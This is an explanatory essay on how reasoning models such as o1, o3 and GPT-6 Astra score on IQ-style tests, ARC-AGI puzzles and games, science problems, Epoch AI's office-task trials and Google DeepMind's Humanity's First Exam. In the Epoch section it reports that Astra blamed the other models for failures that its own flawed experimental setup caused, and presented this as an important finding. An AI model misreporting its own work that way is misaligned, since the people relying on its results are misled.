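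Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale and also calculates separate scores for math and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led the combined scale with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra scored 170 in math, a record, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. In the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 10 points on a set of very hard math problems but lost to it by 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. An overall score can separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is a poor guide to which of two strong models will do better at a particular task.

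### How o1-preview did elsewhere

The test most similar to the matrix test is ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. The puzzles aren't multiple choice, so random guessing almost never works. ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, tested o1-preview on them within a day of the model's release.

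| Model | Minutes per puzzle | Semi-private puzzles | Public puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 14% | 21% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.5% | 8% |

o1-preview did more than twice as well as GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model. With 400 public puzzles, luck is a very unlikely explanation for that. But it only tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took more than ten times as long. Its 4-point lead on the semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish, is too small to mean much on a set of 100.

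This result is weaker than Lott's, in which o1 clearly beat every rival on both IQ tests. The answer format may explain part of the difference. A model that can reason at length can check each of six options against a possible rule and reject those that fail, whereas an ARC-AGI answer has to be right in every square.

o1-preview did much better on ordinary science problems. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave it 105 high-school and college problems that Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had used to test GPT-4 a year earlier. GPT-4 had been allowed outside help, either from a tool that runs code or from the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. These are the numbers of fully correct answers:

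| Problems | o1-preview | GPT-4 with code | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical, by Davis | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 53 without calculation, by Davis | 48 | 31 | 28 |
| 20 numerical, by Aaronson | 18 | 12 | 13 |
| All 105 | 90 | 53 | 47 |

The total of 90 reflects slightly lenient scoring. Davis describes mistakes in three more problems that were counted as correct, and ran only three of 12 similar questions, assuming that o1 would get the others right. The improvement is still large. The problems and answers had been online since September 2023, but Davis doubted that contamination had much effect.

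Most of the remaining mistakes involved spatial reasoning. In one group of questions, an astronaut on the Moon looks towards the Earth or the Sun during an eclipse, and the model has to choose what the astronaut sees. o1 answered correctly for an astronaut on the near side, then gave the same answers for one on the far side, where the Moon blocks the view of the Earth. It also misread the geometry of a simple house-shaped pentagon. These mistakes are surprising because o1 had done well on Lott's test of shapes, although Lott had described the shapes to it in words.

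In another question that o1 got wrong, Aaronson asks where on the IQ scale the number of people drops most from one point to the next. On a bell curve, this happens one standard deviation above average, at about 115. o1 instead gave the point where the number rises most, about 85.

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could become dangerous, had o1-preview and o1-mini work on longer tasks on their own, including AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already tested. METR could not rule out that they were capable of more, because many of their failures looked fixable and small changes to the surrounding software had helped a lot. The result is weak evidence of a limit on o1's abilities, but it shows that a big jump in IQ score did not immediately bring better performance on long tasks done independently.

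OpenAI reported the most impressive scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search, o1 scored 78 percent, compared with just under 70 percent for experts with PhDs. It scored 93 percent in physics. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 83 percent and GPT-4o scored 13 percent. These scores are for the full o1, which was still unreleased, so they probably overstate what the preview version in Lott's test could do.

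### What kind of progress it was

The other tests support Lott's view that AI progress had resumed, at least for OpenAI's models. o1 or its preview scored far higher than GPT-4 or GPT-4o on three very different sets of problems. David Rein, who helped create GPQA and by then worked at METR, thought it plausible that o1 was a fundamental improvement in reasoning.

A more skeptical reading is that the gains were limited to problems whose answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can easily do this for a math problem or a piece of code, but not for a business plan. ARC Prize thought OpenAI had probably used automatic checking for math and code and human ratings for less formal subjects. If so, the gains should be largest in math and code and smaller in subjects where quality is a matter of judgment.

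ARC Prize went further and argued that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning. On this view, the model learned many useful sequences of steps during training and could choose among them or combine them. It would do very well on problems that fit those sequences, even ones it had never seen, but would struggle when a problem called for a new kind of reasoning. That would explain why o1 could be outstanding at competition math and only level with Claude on ARC-AGI.

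Lott's result fits both readings. Each matrix question has one correct option, and a model that had only become better at reusing known methods would also score higher, even on the secret offline questions.

ARC Prize also pointed out that a reasoning model has no single score, because it does better with more time to think. OpenAI had fixed the thinking time for o1-preview without disclosing it. The score of 120 depends on that setting, and more computation might have raised it. Some of the improvement from extra computation also doesn't reflect much intelligence. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43 percent on ARC-AGI, about twice o1-preview's score, by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and testing them against the examples. A search that uses no AI can solve at least half the puzzles if it tries enough programs, whereas people need to consider only a few ideas.

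The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten and prompted partly by o1, whose code name was Strawberry, describes a long series of tests that people expected only a truly intelligent machine to pass. Each time a machine passed one, people decided that the test had not measured intelligence after all. The essay does not discuss IQ tests, but they fit its argument well. Chess was one of its examples, until a computer beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Another was the Winograd schema, which asks what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence. When a GPT model solved it, some scientists suggested that the questions had been in its training data.

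Alexander offers three explanations and accepts all of them to some degree. Intelligence may be easier to imitate than anyone expected. People may be too proud to admit that machines have it. Or intelligence may consist entirely of parts that don't look intelligent once we understand them, which Alexander suspects is closest to the truth.

Changing the standard is sometimes reasonable, though. Chess seemed a good test because people who excel at it are usually good at other difficult things too, but the machine that won was good at nothing else. Matrix tests depend on the same kind of correlation. o1 was a much more general system than a chess computer, as Davis's problems show, but its IQ score alone couldn't show that. Raising the standard only after a model has met it is harder to justify, so the most useful tests are those whose makers say beforehand what a high score would mean.

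### ARC-AGI after o1

ARC Prize has since released two harder versions of its test. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid puzzle with more complicated rules. In April 2025, o3 averaged 136 on the public IQ test but scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A person who scored 136 on a matrix test would expect to do far better on other visual puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The games came out in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). People can solve all of them. At first, every leading model scored below 1 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

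| Model | IQ score | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136, public test | about 3% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 136, offline test | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | none known | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The first two models have the same IQ score, though on different tests, but are about 90 points apart on ARC-AGI-2. Despite their very high IQ scores, o3 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol later did badly on ARC-AGI-3, each a newer kind of puzzle that ordinary people could solve. Both weaknesses were temporary, and Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its release.

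ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Astra's two scores come from different ways of connecting the model to the games. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where only the notes it chose to write carried over from one request to the next. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning. The standard setup is better for comparing companies because it is the same for all their models, but the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions for people, who remember their own thoughts between moves.

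Memory seems to account for most of the gap. In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning setting. A matrix question doesn't require this kind of memory, because the model can solve it in a single reply.

These results also have a human comparison group, which Lott's offline test lacks. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions they needed. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that people would keep their advantage here, and it now acknowledges that they have not.

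That counts against the strongest form of the skeptical reading, because a model that could only replay familiar reasoning should not be able to learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person. Still, ARC Prize does not call Astra an artificial general intelligence, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a model was one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are still problems with checkable answers.

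### Office work and easy questions

Epoch AI has tested models on work that is harder to check. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

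Even so, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. Astra then reported this as an important finding about those models, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup first.

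Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on its combined scale. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. This is the best current support for the view that models improve fastest where answers are easy to check. However, the test is small, its tasks come from a single organization, and the range of tasks that models can do is growing. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

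Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, also finds the newest models' abilities uneven, but in subtler ways than before. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence and argues that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors (Mollick, 2026). Two weeks later, Google DeepMind published a test of only simple questions.

The test, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related questions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave the test to 18 models and measured whether each model consistently answered all four questions in a group correctly over repeated attempts. The best model did so for 92.4 percent of the groups. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First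 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

On a single attempt, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time, so Mollick's view is not far off. But a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four questions in a row right only about 89 percent of the time if its errors are independent. An average IQ score doesn't show this unreliability, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

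The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues removed starting questions that all five models they tested answered correctly in all four attempts. The remaining mistakes are still informative, because 73 percent of them involve seeing what is in a picture, where extra reasoning helps much less than it does with text. A person who can solve the last puzzle on a matrix test can almost certainly count coffee mugs. But although a model working from pictures got about 33 of Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles right in April 2026, the best models still sometimes miscounted everyday objects seven months later.
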